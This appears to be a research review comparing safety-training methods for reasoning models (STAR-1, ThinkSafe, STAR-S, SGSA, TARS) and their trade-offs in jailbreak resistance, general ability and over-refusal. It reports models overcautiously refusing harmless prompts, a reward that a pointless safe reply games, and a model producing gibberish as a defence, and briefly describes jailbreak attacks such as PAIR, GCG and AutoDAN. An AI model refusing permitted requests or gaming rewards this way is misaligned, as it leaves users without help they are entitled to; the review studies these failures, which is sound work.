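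Suppose a model gives eight responses to a harmless prompt, six with a search and two without. Four of the six responses with a search answer the question and two refuse, while both direct responses answer it. With rewards of 1.5 for answering and 0.5 for refusing, the mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each answer has an advantage of about 0.58. The four answers that used a search have a combined advantage of 2.31, twice the 1.15 of the two direct answers.

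Before normalisation, the weight is $(8/6)^{0.5}\approx1.155$ for each search and $(8/2)^{0.5}=2$ for each direct response. Dividing by the average over all eight responses, 1.366, gives weights of about 0.85 and 1.46. The combined advantage of the successful searches falls to 1.95 and that of the direct responses rises to 1.69, so training still favours successful searches in total, but only slightly.

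IFPO makes the model learn more from the rarer choice, whether or not that choice worked. If both direct responses had been refusals, IFPO would have pushed the model away from direct responses more strongly than GRPO would have.

IFPO reduced searching by about 10% compared with GRPO by the end of training. Another attempt, which subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each search on a harmless prompt, made the model stop searching on these prompts altogether within 50 steps. On Qwen3-4B, IFPO raised average general ability from 76.5% with GRPO to 79.1%. Safety was almost the same, at 98.9% compared with 99.1%, but over-refusal, the problem ASCL was meant to solve, rose from 4.4% to 6.0%.

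### Whether these findings contradict STAR-1

The new studies contradict STAR-1 less than their conclusions suggest. Jin and colleagues' full-rules prompt covered all twelve categories at once. When they trained models with the rules for one category, as STAR-1 does, the models resisted attacks better.

Llama-3-8B also had less room to improve, since it already refused over 99% of plain StrongREJECT requests before training, far more than DeepSeek's students did. STAR-1's teacher, R1, is much larger than the 8-billion-parameter models that wrote their own traces for Jin and colleagues. Llama-3-8B's low pass rate in the GPT-4o filter suggests that it struggled to reason from the rules. A long policy might confuse a small model even if it helps a strong teacher.

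Over-refusal is the more serious objection to STAR-1, whose main results cover only safety and general ability. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, two STAR-1 models refused an average of 31% of harmless XSTest prompts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that STAR-1 raised the 7-billion-parameter student's over-refusal from 1.6% to 36.4%. SafePATH, which trains a model to begin its reasoning with a short safety reminder and uses no written policy, raised it to 41.2%. RealSafe-R1, which does not cite detailed policies, also refused many harmless prompts. Severe over-refusal can therefore occur without rules, and STAR-1's lack of harmless examples could explain much of its over-refusal.

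Training from a written policy can also work with less over-refusal. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses context distillation, with the model as its own teacher. On Fortress, a difficult jailbreak test, the method reduced attack success by up to 45.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with less over-refusal than other training methods.

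## Who writes the reasoning: a stronger teacher or the model itself

DeepSeek-R1 generated STAR-1's traces, and most of the models trained on them are DeepSeek's distilled students. Jia and colleagues also tried the data on Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, a small IBM model with a different architecture and pretraining data. SFT on STAR-1 raised the average AttaQ score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student by 0.39 but Granite's by only 0.02. If safety reasoning data work well only on models related to the teacher, a developer can't count on a good downloaded dataset to work on its model, and it may be better to have each model generate its own data.

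### Why STAR-1 barely helped Granite

Jia and colleagues think the data suited DeepSeek's student because R1 had also written the student's original training data. To check this, they used Min-K% Probability, a measure that other researchers had developed to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. It considers only the tokens that the model finds hardest to predict. If $E$ is the $K$% of tokens in a text $x$ to which the model gives the lowest probability, the score is

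$$-\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i\in E}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

A low score means that even the least expected words are not very unlikely under the model. With $K=60$, DeepSeek's student had lower scores on STAR-1 than Granite did.

This confirms that the text was more familiar to DeepSeek's student, but it doesn't show that familiarity caused the gain in safety. With only two models, any other difference between them could be responsible. The most obvious is that Granite started out safer and had less room to improve. Qwen3-8B fits this explanation, since it started at 0.73 and gained only 0.05.

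A high starting score can't be the whole explanation, though. Granite finished below the DeepSeek student, so it still had room to improve, and RL on STAR-1's prompts gave it better scores than SFT in most categories of harm. Granite could learn from the prompts, so R1's responses are a more likely obstacle. Testing an equally unsafe model from another family would distinguish the two explanations, but Jia and colleagues did not do this.

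### Seven teachers and six students

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (April 2026) varied both the teacher and the student, using seven reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters as teachers and six ordinary chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion as students. The teachers answered prompts from STAR-1's pool of about 41,000, each shown with the matching safety policy, and Llama Guard filtered the results.

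Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to these prompts, but they did not reliably produce safer students. Some teachers did poorly even with students built on the same base model, which suggests that a shared base is not enough. The teacher's size had a clearer effect on the students' general ability. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the largest student, lost 48% to 57% of its score on mathematics and general knowledge after training on traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

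The researchers then sampled eight responses from the trained student models for each harmful prompt. For many prompts where a single response had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The student models had learned to reason about safety but did not do it every time, and the researchers suspected the failures came from behavior retained from the original chat model.

To test this, they ran each response through the student as it was before and after training, and compared the two models' internal activity at the last token. If the activity vectors are $h_{\text{before}}$ and $h_{\text{after}}$, their cosine similarity is

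$$\frac{h_{\text{after}}\cdot h_{\text{before}}}{\|h_{\text{after}}\|\,\|h_{\text{before}}\|}$$

Unsafe responses had higher similarity than safe ones, so training had changed the model's internal state less on those responses. The proposed remedy generates eight responses to each request and returns the one with the lowest similarity. On average, this cut the attack success rate by 28.2% on DAN, a set of jailbreaks, by 31.3% on WildJailbreak and by 35.4% on StrongREJECT. These are relative reductions, so a rate of 40% on StrongREJECT would fall to about 26%. After a further RL stage, the reductions were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%, respectively.

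The method makes every answer slower, because the system must write eight responses and keep a copy of the original model to check them. It also lowered scores by 7.6% on the school mathematics test GSM8K and by 11.4% on the general knowledge test MMLU, which is more than the "minimal loss" the abstract describes. It did almost nothing against the jailbreak attack PAIR, which succeeded 18% of the time against the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with or without the selection step.

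The similarity result may also have a simpler explanation. The training data consist of refusals with safety reasoning, so training should change the model most on that kind of text, and any response that isn't a refusal would look more like the original model's. Picking the least similar response would then mean picking the one most like a refusal. Testing harmless prompts that look dangerous would show whether this happens, but the study's main results cover only harmful prompts, mathematics and general knowledge.

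### The safety tax

*SAVeR²* (2026) gives the safety tax a formal definition. If $J(\theta)$ is a model's performance on reasoning tasks, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are its parameters before and after safety training, the tax is

$$\max\big(0,\ J(\theta_0)-J(\theta)\big)$$

The term comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on two kinds of refusal. One was a sample of 1,000 harmful prompts from SafeChain with their long traces. The other was the paper's own dataset, DirectRefusal, in which every trace is "I should not answer this question!" followed by a refusal. The table's last column shows the share of harmful answers to 1,000 questions from BeaverTails, and GPQA is a test of graduate-level science. All figures are percentages.

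| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average ability | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but erased all its gains from reasoning training, and it then scored lower on these tests than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered the model's score by 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers.

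DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, while s1.1-32B lost 7 and LIMO-32B, a third reasoning model, lost 8. A DeepSeek model had written SafeChain, so Huang and colleagues guessed that a model loses less ability when the training text resembles its own. The DeepSeek student also gained less safety than s1.1-32B, with harmful answers falling only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so it may have lost less ability because the training changed it less. But LIMO-32B lost the most ability and became no safer, so the loss doesn't come only from gaining safety.

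### Rewriting the same traces in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the guess about foreign text more directly. They had s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, rewrite the traces and answers from an existing dataset in its own words. When a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task, they kept the original text instead. They then trained s1.1-7B on the resulting set.

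They did this with DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, a dataset whose traces follow three fixed steps. Before training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four tests of reasoning and knowledge and 38.3% on safety.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
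| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting preserved much more of the model's ability, with little loss of safety. The benefit grew as a larger share of the examples was rewritten. With 600 examples from DirectRefusal, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were.

The pattern across datasets suggests that something besides authorship contributed to the improvements. The two large improvements came from the datasets with rigid templates. Training on a thousand copies of one sentence teaches a model to stop thinking, and rewriting them replaces that sentence with varied text, which could help no matter which model writes it. STAR-1 already had full, varied traces, so it is the cleaner test of the effect of another model's wording, and rewriting it recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost. Having R1 rewrite DirectRefusal would have shown how much of the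 benefit came from variety alone.

Training settings probably matter too. Both safety-tax studies updated every parameter at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. Jia and colleagues used a tenth of that rate, and after training on STAR-1, their 7-billion-parameter student lost only 1.7 points on GPQA and none on AIME 2024. Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on the rewritten DirectRefusal with a form of LoRA and a lower learning rate. The model scored 98.7% on safety, and its reasoning score rose slightly, to 59.2%. The matching run on the original text isn't a usable comparison because its safety scores on three tests were identical to the untrained model's, as if the training had had no effect.

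### How ThinkSafe gets a model to write its own refusals

Rewriting still requires reasoning traces from another source. In ThinkSafe, which Lee and colleagues proposed in January 2026, the model being trained writes all its own data, but an unsafe model writes unsafe responses. If asked how to kill a neighbour's dog without anyone finding out, it may treat the question as a problem to solve and plan an answer.

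Filtering doesn't solve this. Lee and colleagues applied SafeChain's rule to the model's own output, keeping a prompt only if all five of its responses were safe. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability $\alpha$, the prompt stays in the dataset with probability $\alpha^5$. That is 59% for a prompt the model answers safely 90% of the time, but only 0.2% for one it answers safely 30% of the time. The filter therefore tends to keep the prompts from which the model has least to learn. Training on this data made Qwen3-8B no safer.

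ThinkSafe instead puts a short instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." Because the model has been told to refuse, it only has to explain why. In the dog example, it might write that poisoning an animal is cruel and illegal, which it had already learned but did not use when simply asked for a method. Harmless prompts get no instruction, and the model answers them as usual.

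Llama Guard then removes unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest without the instruction. This is also context distillation, but it uses a two-sentence instruction instead of OpenAI's policy.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason for preferring the model's own text. Let $p$ be the model's original distribution of responses to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share of these that the filter accepts, and $p^+$ the distribution of the accepted ones. If $r$ is the distribution of the training responses, all of which pass the filter, then

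$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=-\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

The left side measures how far the training data are from the model's usual behaviour. The first term on the right is the distance that is unavoidable, whoever writes the data. If the filter accepts 10% of the model's responses, this term is $-\log 0.1\approx2.3$. The second term is any extra distance, and is zero only when the training responses have the same distribution as the model's own accepted responses.

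That holds for ThinkSafe's harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the instruction changes what the model writes, which adds some distance there too. ThinkSafe's data are closer than a teacher's only if the instruction changes the responses less than switching to the teacher would. Lee and colleagues state this condition and acknowledge that a small distance doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities.

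### ThinkSafe against teacher data

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with SafeChain and STAR-1 on seven models, using LoRA throughout. The table shows three of them. Attack success is the average over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, over-refusal is measured on XSTest, and general ability is the average over four tests of mathematics and science. All figures are percentages.

| Model and measure | Untrained | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
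|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: attack success | 26.0 | 38.9 | 18.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B: over-refusal | 0.4 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B: general ability | 76.1 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek student, 7B: attack success | 57.9 | 50.5 | 49.9 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek student, 7B: over-refusal | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek student, 7B: general ability | 69.2 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek student, 8B: attack success | 52.0 | 44.4 | 14.1 | 24.9 |
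| DeepSeek student, 8B: over-refusal | 0.4 | 1.6 | 12.0 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek student, 8B: general ability | 67.7 | 64.1 | 64.5 | 67.6 |

ThinkSafe protected two of these models best and caused very little over-refusal. STAR-1 protected the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek student better than ThinkSafe did, but that student lost 3 points of general ability and refused 12% of harmless prompts.

The evidence that foreign text causes a safety tax is weaker. Teacher data lowered general ability on the 8-billion-parameter student but not on Qwen3-8B, where all three datasets raised it. Lee and colleagues also measured how unfamiliar each dataset was to the models before training, using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. For Qwen3-1.7B, STAR-1's perplexity was 7.35 and ThinkSafe's was 1.55. Yet training on the less familiar STAR-1 data did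 not lower that model's general ability, which was 64.9% before training, 65.0% after STAR-1 and 64.4% after ThinkSafe.

The datasets in these comparisons also differ in more than who wrote the reasoning. ThinkSafe uses SafeChain's tens of thousands of prompts, while STAR-1 has 1,000 examples. LoRA may also have lowered STAR-1's results, since the 7-billion-parameter student trained on it answered only 52% of StrongREJECT requests safely here, compared with 99% in Wang and colleagues' tests. SafeChain is the fairer comparison because it shares ThinkSafe's prompts, but its teacher was not told to refuse. Some of ThinkSafe's lead must come from its instruction to refuse, which a developer could give to any teacher.

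Lee and colleagues gave the refusal instruction to other teachers. In the most informative experiment, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student each wrote data with that instruction, and each then trained on the other's data. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of general ability, which left it well below the DeepSeek model whose traces it had trained on. This is strong evidence that training on text from a different model family can reduce a model's general ability even when the two models are about the same size.

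Training on data from Qwen3, a safer teacher, improved the DeepSeek student's safety average by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 points for data it wrote itself. This average combines the three attack success rates with over-refusal. The student's general ability fell with Qwen3's data but rose from 53.8% to 57.3% with its own.

The reasoning traces mattered too, even when the model had written them itself. When Lee and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student on the refusals without the traces, it became slightly less safe than before. The Tsinghua study had also found that training this model on refusals with empty traces did not make it safer.

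ThinkSafe is faster than RL. On Qwen3-0.6B, generating the data took 0.45 hours and training took 2.6 hours, while an RL run with a safety reward took 21.3 hours and left the model less safe. ThinkSafe has no such advantage over ready-made teacher data, because it requires a new dataset for every model, whereas anyone can download STAR-1 and train on its 1,000 examples in under an hour.

### STAR-S: repeated rounds with safety rules

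A model that has become safer by training on data it wrote should be able to write better data. *STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds a loop on this idea and tests it on two 14-billion-parameter reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and a model distilled from DeepSeek.

In each round, the model answers 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak while given a list of rules, five about safety and some general ones about being helpful. Wu and colleagues make the task harder by starting some traces with a flawed passage that the original model wrote without the rules. The model has to correct the mistake as it continues. If it fails to refuse a harmful prompt, it gets another attempt with a hint that the request is harmful and the opening may be wrong. A classifier called WildGuard keeps refusals of harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones.

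SFT then trains the original model on the surviving examples, with the rules removed. Training skips the flawed opening, so the model learns to recover from the mistake without learning to make it. The improved model writes the data for the next round, but training always restarts from the original model. Wu and colleagues also reuse general-purpose examples from the first round and limit the number of rounds, because models trained repeatedly on their own output can deteriorate.

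They compared two rounds of STAR-S with data from three much larger models, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Kimi-K2-Thinking, which had the same rules. The table gives the average percentage of safe responses to six kinds of jailbreak. The second row shows ordinary context distillation, in which the model apparently wrote its own data in a single round without flawed openings or hints.

| Training data | DeepSeek student, 14B | Qwen3-14B |
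|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Own traces, one round | 81.1 | 87.4 |
| GLM-4.5 traces | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp traces | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking traces | 87.4 | 89.2 |
| STAR-S, two rounds | 93.6 | 95.8 |

STAR-S did better than training on reasoning from any of the three teachers, though only narrowly for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. But the comparison favours STAR-S, since the teachers wrote only once and without the hints and flawed openings. When the student also wrote only once, reasoning from all three teachers gave better results than its own on the DeepSeek student, and reasoning from two of the three did on Qwen3-14B. So the advantage of STAR-S seems to come more from harder exercises and second attempts than from the model writing its own reasoning. Nobody has tried the same exercises with a strong teacher.

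Both the loop and the single round left general ability within half a point of the original on both models. Over-refusal after STAR-S was 11.6% for the DeepSeek student and 14.1% for Qwen3-14B. Removing the general rules about helpfulness raised these rates to 15.9% and 18.7% but hardly changed safety.

### Harmful requests inside images

An instruction to refuse can fail when the harm is harder for the model to recognise. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests and an instruction like ThinkSafe's to LLaVA-CoT, a model that reasons about images as well as text. The instruction cut attack success from 55.6% to 0% when the requests were ordinary text, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when the same requests appeared as writing inside an image. Part of this gap may instead arise because LLaVA-CoT doesn't use its reasoning mode when there is no image.

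The researchers also found that a good trace could come with a bad answer, and vice versa. Their method, self-guided safety alignment (SGSA), therefore controls the two separately. The model first drafts a trace with a general safety instruction. It then revises the draft with guidance about the harm in the request, and finally writes an answer with separate guidance about what to decide. The model gets no guidance for harmless prompts.

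In tests that removed parts of the method, LLaVA-CoT's attack success rate fell from 58.1% before training to 51.4% after the model was trained on its own unguided responses. Adding the general instruction lowered the rate to 40.5%, and guidance for the trace lowered it to 29.9%. With guidance for the answer as well, it fell to 1.7%.

To compare with teacher data, Yousaf and colleagues used the same 4,055 inputs as Think-in-Safety, an existing dataset with traces from a stronger model, and trained with the same settings. This is one of the cleaner tests of whether it matters who writes the reasoning, although SGSA's guidance is another difference between the two datasets. R1-OneVision is the second model they tested. The figures are percentages, and general ability is the average score on five tests of questions about images.

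| Model and training data | Attack success | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT, untrained | 58.1 | 30.7 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-CoT, teacher traces | 2.8 | 71.7 | 61.1 |
| LLaVA-CoT, own traces (SGSA) | 1.7 | 55.9 | 62.2 |
| R1-OneVision, untrained | 60.3 | 33.4 | 63.1 |
| R1-OneVision, teacher traces | 1.3 | 69.5 | 58.2 |
| R1-OneVision, own traces (SGSA) | 2.6 | 58.7 | 62.6 |

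Training on either kind of data stopped nearly all the attacks, but models trained on their own traces refused fewer harmless requests than those trained on a teacher's. In one example, the input shows people playing basketball, and the user asks whether the sentence "Shoot!!" is safe in that context. The model trained on teacher traces identified the sporting meaning but refused because the word could also be violent. The SGSA model, trained on its own traces, answered that the sentence was safe.

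Even so, SGSA raised over-refusal by about 25 points on each model. A model trained on its own traces can pick up less of another model's caution, but it can still learn to refuse too much.

### What the model cannot write for itself

In all three self-writing methods, the model writes the explanation, but the verdict comes from outside it. ThinkSafe takes each prompt's label, harmful or harmless, from an existing dataset and conveys it to the model through the instruction. STAR-S uses written rules, hints and a classifier, and SGSA uses guidance for each stage.

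A mistake in the verdict would therefore end up in the training data. If a dataset wrongly labelled a question about killing a computer process as harmful, ThinkSafe would instruct the model to refuse it. The model would probably generate a reason for refusing, and Llama Guard would accept the result because a refusal is safe.

Models seem to need very little training to start refusing. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on just 10 examples from STAR-1, and its average safety rate rose from 38.3% to 98.2%, about the same as with all 1,000. They conclude that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. But the model then answered only 30.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, down from 100%. It had learned to refuse, which is much easier than learning which requests to refuse. Training on 10 examples from R1-ACT, all with harmful requests, had a similar effect, and the model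 answered 43.8% of the harmless prompts. With the full set of 959, which also includes examples of judging a request harmless, it answered 81.2%.

An instruction to refuse can't add knowledge that the model lacks. Suppose a model doesn't know that a certain mixture of cleaning products gives off a toxic gas. If it is told that a request for the recipe is harmful, it can refuse, but it can't explain the danger in its reasoning trace. After training, nothing in that trace would help the model recognise a similar request without the instruction. A teacher model that knows the chemistry could include that explanation.

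Lee and colleagues acknowledge that ThinkSafe depends on knowledge from earlier safety training and might not work on a model that had none. Their results also suggest this. ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-8B's average attack success rate by nearly four-fifths, but it lowered the rate for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, a much less safe model, only from 67.0% to 55.9%. Model size could explain some of the difference, since ThinkSafe also helped the smallest Qwen3 model less than the larger ones.

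Detailed rules can make up for some of the missing judgement, as in deliberative alignment. But the model has to be able to apply them, and most of the responses Llama-3-8B wrote from such rules failed Jin and colleagues' filter.

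## TARS and the share of harmless prompts

Ten examples can be enough to teach a model to refuse, but the model may then refuse harmless requests too. Developers usually address this by adding harmless prompts to the training data. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (July 2025), Kim, Tajwar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested how many to add in RL. They trained the same small model on five mixtures, ranging from 10% to 90% harmful prompts.

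TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety) starts from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. It first uses a light round of SFT on traces from DeepSeek-R1 to teach the model to reason before answering, then trains it with RL on 2,000 prompts.

### Three kinds of prompt and two rewards

| Kind of prompt | Sources | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | WildJailbreak, the safety dataset Aegis, and attacks generated against the model itself | A plan for stealing and selling trade secrets |
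| Harmless | UltraFeedback, a collection of ordinary instructions | What to buy at local markets while travelling |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | The easier part of OR-Bench | How to set up a clearly labelled parody account of a public figure |

The researchers generated the attacks with rainbow teaming, an automatic search that rewrites prompts across ten kinds of risk and twelve styles, such as slang and role play, and keeps the most successful ones. Language models created the OR-Bench prompts by rewriting harmful requests so that they sound harmful but aren't.

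Let $\lambda$ be the share of harmful prompts. The harmless remainder is always half UltraFeedback and half OR-Bench, so $\lambda=0.7$ means 1,400 harmful prompts and 300 of each harmless kind. Each response earns the reward

$$r=r_f\times\begin{cases}r_s & \text{if the prompt is harmful}\\ r_n & \text{if the prompt is harmless}\end{cases}$$

The format score $r_f$ is 1 if the response has the markers that open and close a reasoning trace, in the right order, and 0 otherwise. For the safety score $r_s$, OpenAI's Moderation API rates the answer from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm. $r_s$ is 1 if the highest rating $m$ is below 0.1 and $1-m$ otherwise. For the task score $r_n$, a general preference model gives the answer a number $g$, which a sigmoid function converts to $r_n=1/(1+e^{-g})$, a value between 0 and 1. Neither the safety score nor the task score depends on the content of the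 trace.

If a user asks how to make a Molotov cocktail, a refusal with a harm rating of 0.02 earns 1, and a partial recipe rated 0.6 earns 0.4. A pointless reply such as "Cocktails are sweet" also earns 1, because it is safe. A refusal without the closing marker earns 0. If the user instead asks how to kill a Python process, and the preference model scores a useful answer at $g=2$ and a refusal at $g=-1$, the answer earns 0.88 and the refusal earns 0.27.

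With these numbers, a model that refuses everything has an average reward of $\lambda+0.27(1-\lambda)$. A model that refuses only the harmful prompts and answers the rest well gets $\lambda+0.88(1-\lambda)$. The difference is 0.55 when 10% of the prompts are harmful, 0.06 when 90% are, and zero when all of them are.

### Why training on harmful prompts alone failed

In early runs with only harmful prompts, Kim and colleagues found that the reward quickly reached its maximum and the responses became much shorter. TARS uses GRPO with eight responses per prompt. Once all eight are safe, none has an advantage over the others, whether the model reasoned carefully or refused in one line. The researchers found that the model settled on the shortest kind of reasoning it had seen during SFT. When the SFT data included empty traces, the model stopped reasoning.

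The model trained only on harmful prompts also refused some harmless ones. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, it cited the risk of helping someone injure a player and declined to explain. The model trained on an equal mixture of harmful and harmless prompts reasoned for longer and gave a detailed answer. The answer wasn't good, because it said that referees penalise shots aimed at the back of the net, but it would count as a success on a test of over-refusal.

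Jin and colleagues' CADA also used RL on harmful prompts alone, but over-refusal did not rise. Unlike TARS, CADA rewarded refusals without reasoning less than refusals with reasoning.

Kim and colleagues also tried scoring responses to harmful prompts with the preference model, which penalises unhelpful refusals. This gave about the same trade-off between safety and compliance as adding harmless prompts, but over a narrower range. They preferred adding harmless prompts because it let a developer choose a safer but less helpful model.

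### The sweep from 10% to 90% harmful

The researchers trained models on sets in which 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the prompts were harmful. They measured safety as the share of attacks the model resisted, using requests from HarmBench, and compliance as the share of harmless XSTest prompts it did not refuse. Besides PAIR and PAP, they attacked the models with GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to the request, and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks.

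As the share of harmful training prompts rose, the models resisted more attacks, refused more harmless prompts and reasoned more briefly. Reasoning length also varied with the request. The model trained on the equal mixture averaged 290 tokens of reasoning on requests for hate speech and 457 on requests for advice that needs an expert, where the right response is less obvious.

Kim and colleagues ran the same sweep with three other methods, using the same starting SFT model, the same prompts and similar amounts of computing. The first was further SFT on eight R1 responses per prompt. The second was a form of direct preference optimisation that used the TARS reward to rank R1's responses in pairs. The third was RL without reasoning. TARS had the best trade-off, and RL without reasoning did better than SFT with reasoning. Under PAIR, the TARS model trained on the equal mixture resisted 94.5%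 of attacks when it completed its trace, compared with 73.0% for the SFT model.

The researchers suggest that TARS works partly because it teaches the model to separate harmful from harmless prompts before reasoning. They projected the models' internal activity into two dimensions and measured the gap between attack prompts and harmless XSTest prompts. Carnegie Mellon University's *TARS* project page gives a gap of 2.21 for TARS, 1.45 for preference training, 1.03 for SFT and 0.88 for RL without reasoning. But RL without reasoning beat SFT despite having the smallest gap, so the gap does not explain the ranking well.

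### Why SFT hardly responded to the ratio

Changing the ratio moved the RL models along a clear curve but had little effect on SFT or preference training. Kim and colleagues argue that this is because both methods learn from fixed responses and fit the training prompts too closely, while RL lets a model discover which of its own responses work. Neither keeping the best 8 of 16 R1 responses nor, in a separate run, training for longer improved SFT much. The learning rate mattered more than either.

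The learning rate may be part of the problem. The main SFT comparison used $3\times10^{-4}$, 60 times the rate that worked best in the Tsinghua study, where Zhang and colleagues found that high rates made a larger model less safe and worse at reasoning. The teacher's responses may also contribute. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* describes no safety instruction for R1, and in the Tsinghua study, R1's responses without one gave a student little protection against PAIR. If the harmful examples barely teach refusal, adding more will not change much.

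The share of harmless prompts strongly affects results with other SFT data. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* trains models to restate a request, judge whether it is harmful, and then either stop or solve the problem. The researchers varied the number of harmless examples in their dataset of about 1,000 examples. The table gives percentages for two DeepSeek students, with the rate of harmful responses averaged over plain requests and jailbreaks.

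| Harmless examples | 7B: harmful responses | 7B: over-refusal | 8B: harmful responses | 8B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 84.4 | 1.6 | 84.8 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 78.0 | 2.1 | 52.0 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 51.6 | 3.7 | 25.2 |
| 100 | 14.3 | 31.6 | 4.8 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 73.4 | 2.0 | 73.8 | 0.8 |
| Untrained model | 82.2 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 0.4 |

With 500 harmless examples, the models were almost as unsafe as before training. The length of the examples probably contributed, because the harmful ones contain a few short sentences and no answer, while the harmless ones keep most of R1's long trace. Suppose each harmful example has 70 tokens and each harmless one has 1,000. With 900 harmful and 100 harmless examples, the average would be 163 tokens, close to the paper's reported 167, and the harmless examples would supply 61% of the tokens. In an equal mixture, they would supply 93%. SFT trains the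 model on every token, so the share of examples can be a poor guide to how much each kind influences the model.

### Adding harmless examples to two SFT datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested the value of the 100 harmless XSTest prompts in their training data by leaving them out of three datasets, those with the improved prompt, short traces and checklists. Without the harmless prompts, over-refusal on the 7-billion-parameter student reached 54.7% (82 of the 150 test prompts). With them, it was at most 12.0% (18 prompts), but attack success rose from 1.3–2.0% (2 or 3 unsafe responses in 150 attempts) to 4.0–7.3% (6 to 11).

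Wang and colleagues added harmless examples to STAR-1. GPT-4o rewrote each of the 1,000 harmful requests as a harmless one with a similar structure, and R1 answered it. GPT-4o then scored the reasoning and answer for safety, quality of reasoning and willingness to help, and 915 examples got full marks. Wang and colleagues trained two models on STAR-1 with 100, 500 or all 915 of these. They measured compliance on XSTest as

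$$\frac{N_{\text{full}}+0.5\,N_{\text{partial}}}{N_{\text{test}}}$$

where $N_{\text{full}}$ and $N_{\text{partial}}$ are the numbers of prompts that the model answered fully and refused in part. Adding harmless examples raised average compliance from 68.9% to 78.1% and lowered the safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%. Average reasoning ability rose slightly, from 56.3% to 57.2%.

Harmless examples reduced over-refusal far more in the Tsinghua study than in the enlarged STAR-1, even though they made up only 9% of the Tsinghua data and nearly half of STAR-1. This is probably because the Tsinghua examples came from XSTest, as did the test prompts. Kim and colleagues found that such overlap can greatly affect results. When they retrained two models with an earlier defence but left out the XSTest prompts, compliance on XSTest fell slightly for the Llama model and drastically for the Mistral model,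 which had learned to produce gibberish as a defence.

### Which harmless prompts to add

Obviously harmless prompts do little to teach a model the difference between a dangerous request and one that only sounds dangerous. In TARS, including OR-Bench prompts in the training data reduced refusals without reducing safety, most clearly when at least half of the prompts were harmful. The test set, XSTest, is separate from OR-Bench, but both contain harmless prompts that sound harmful, so the test suits this kind of training data.

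*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared two sets of harmless examples. For the first, the researchers took phrases from the harmful training data that a model might learn to associate with refusal, and wrote 248 harmless prompts around them. The second set was about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Training with Alpaca led to strong over-refusal, while the 248 matched examples gave a much better balance between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

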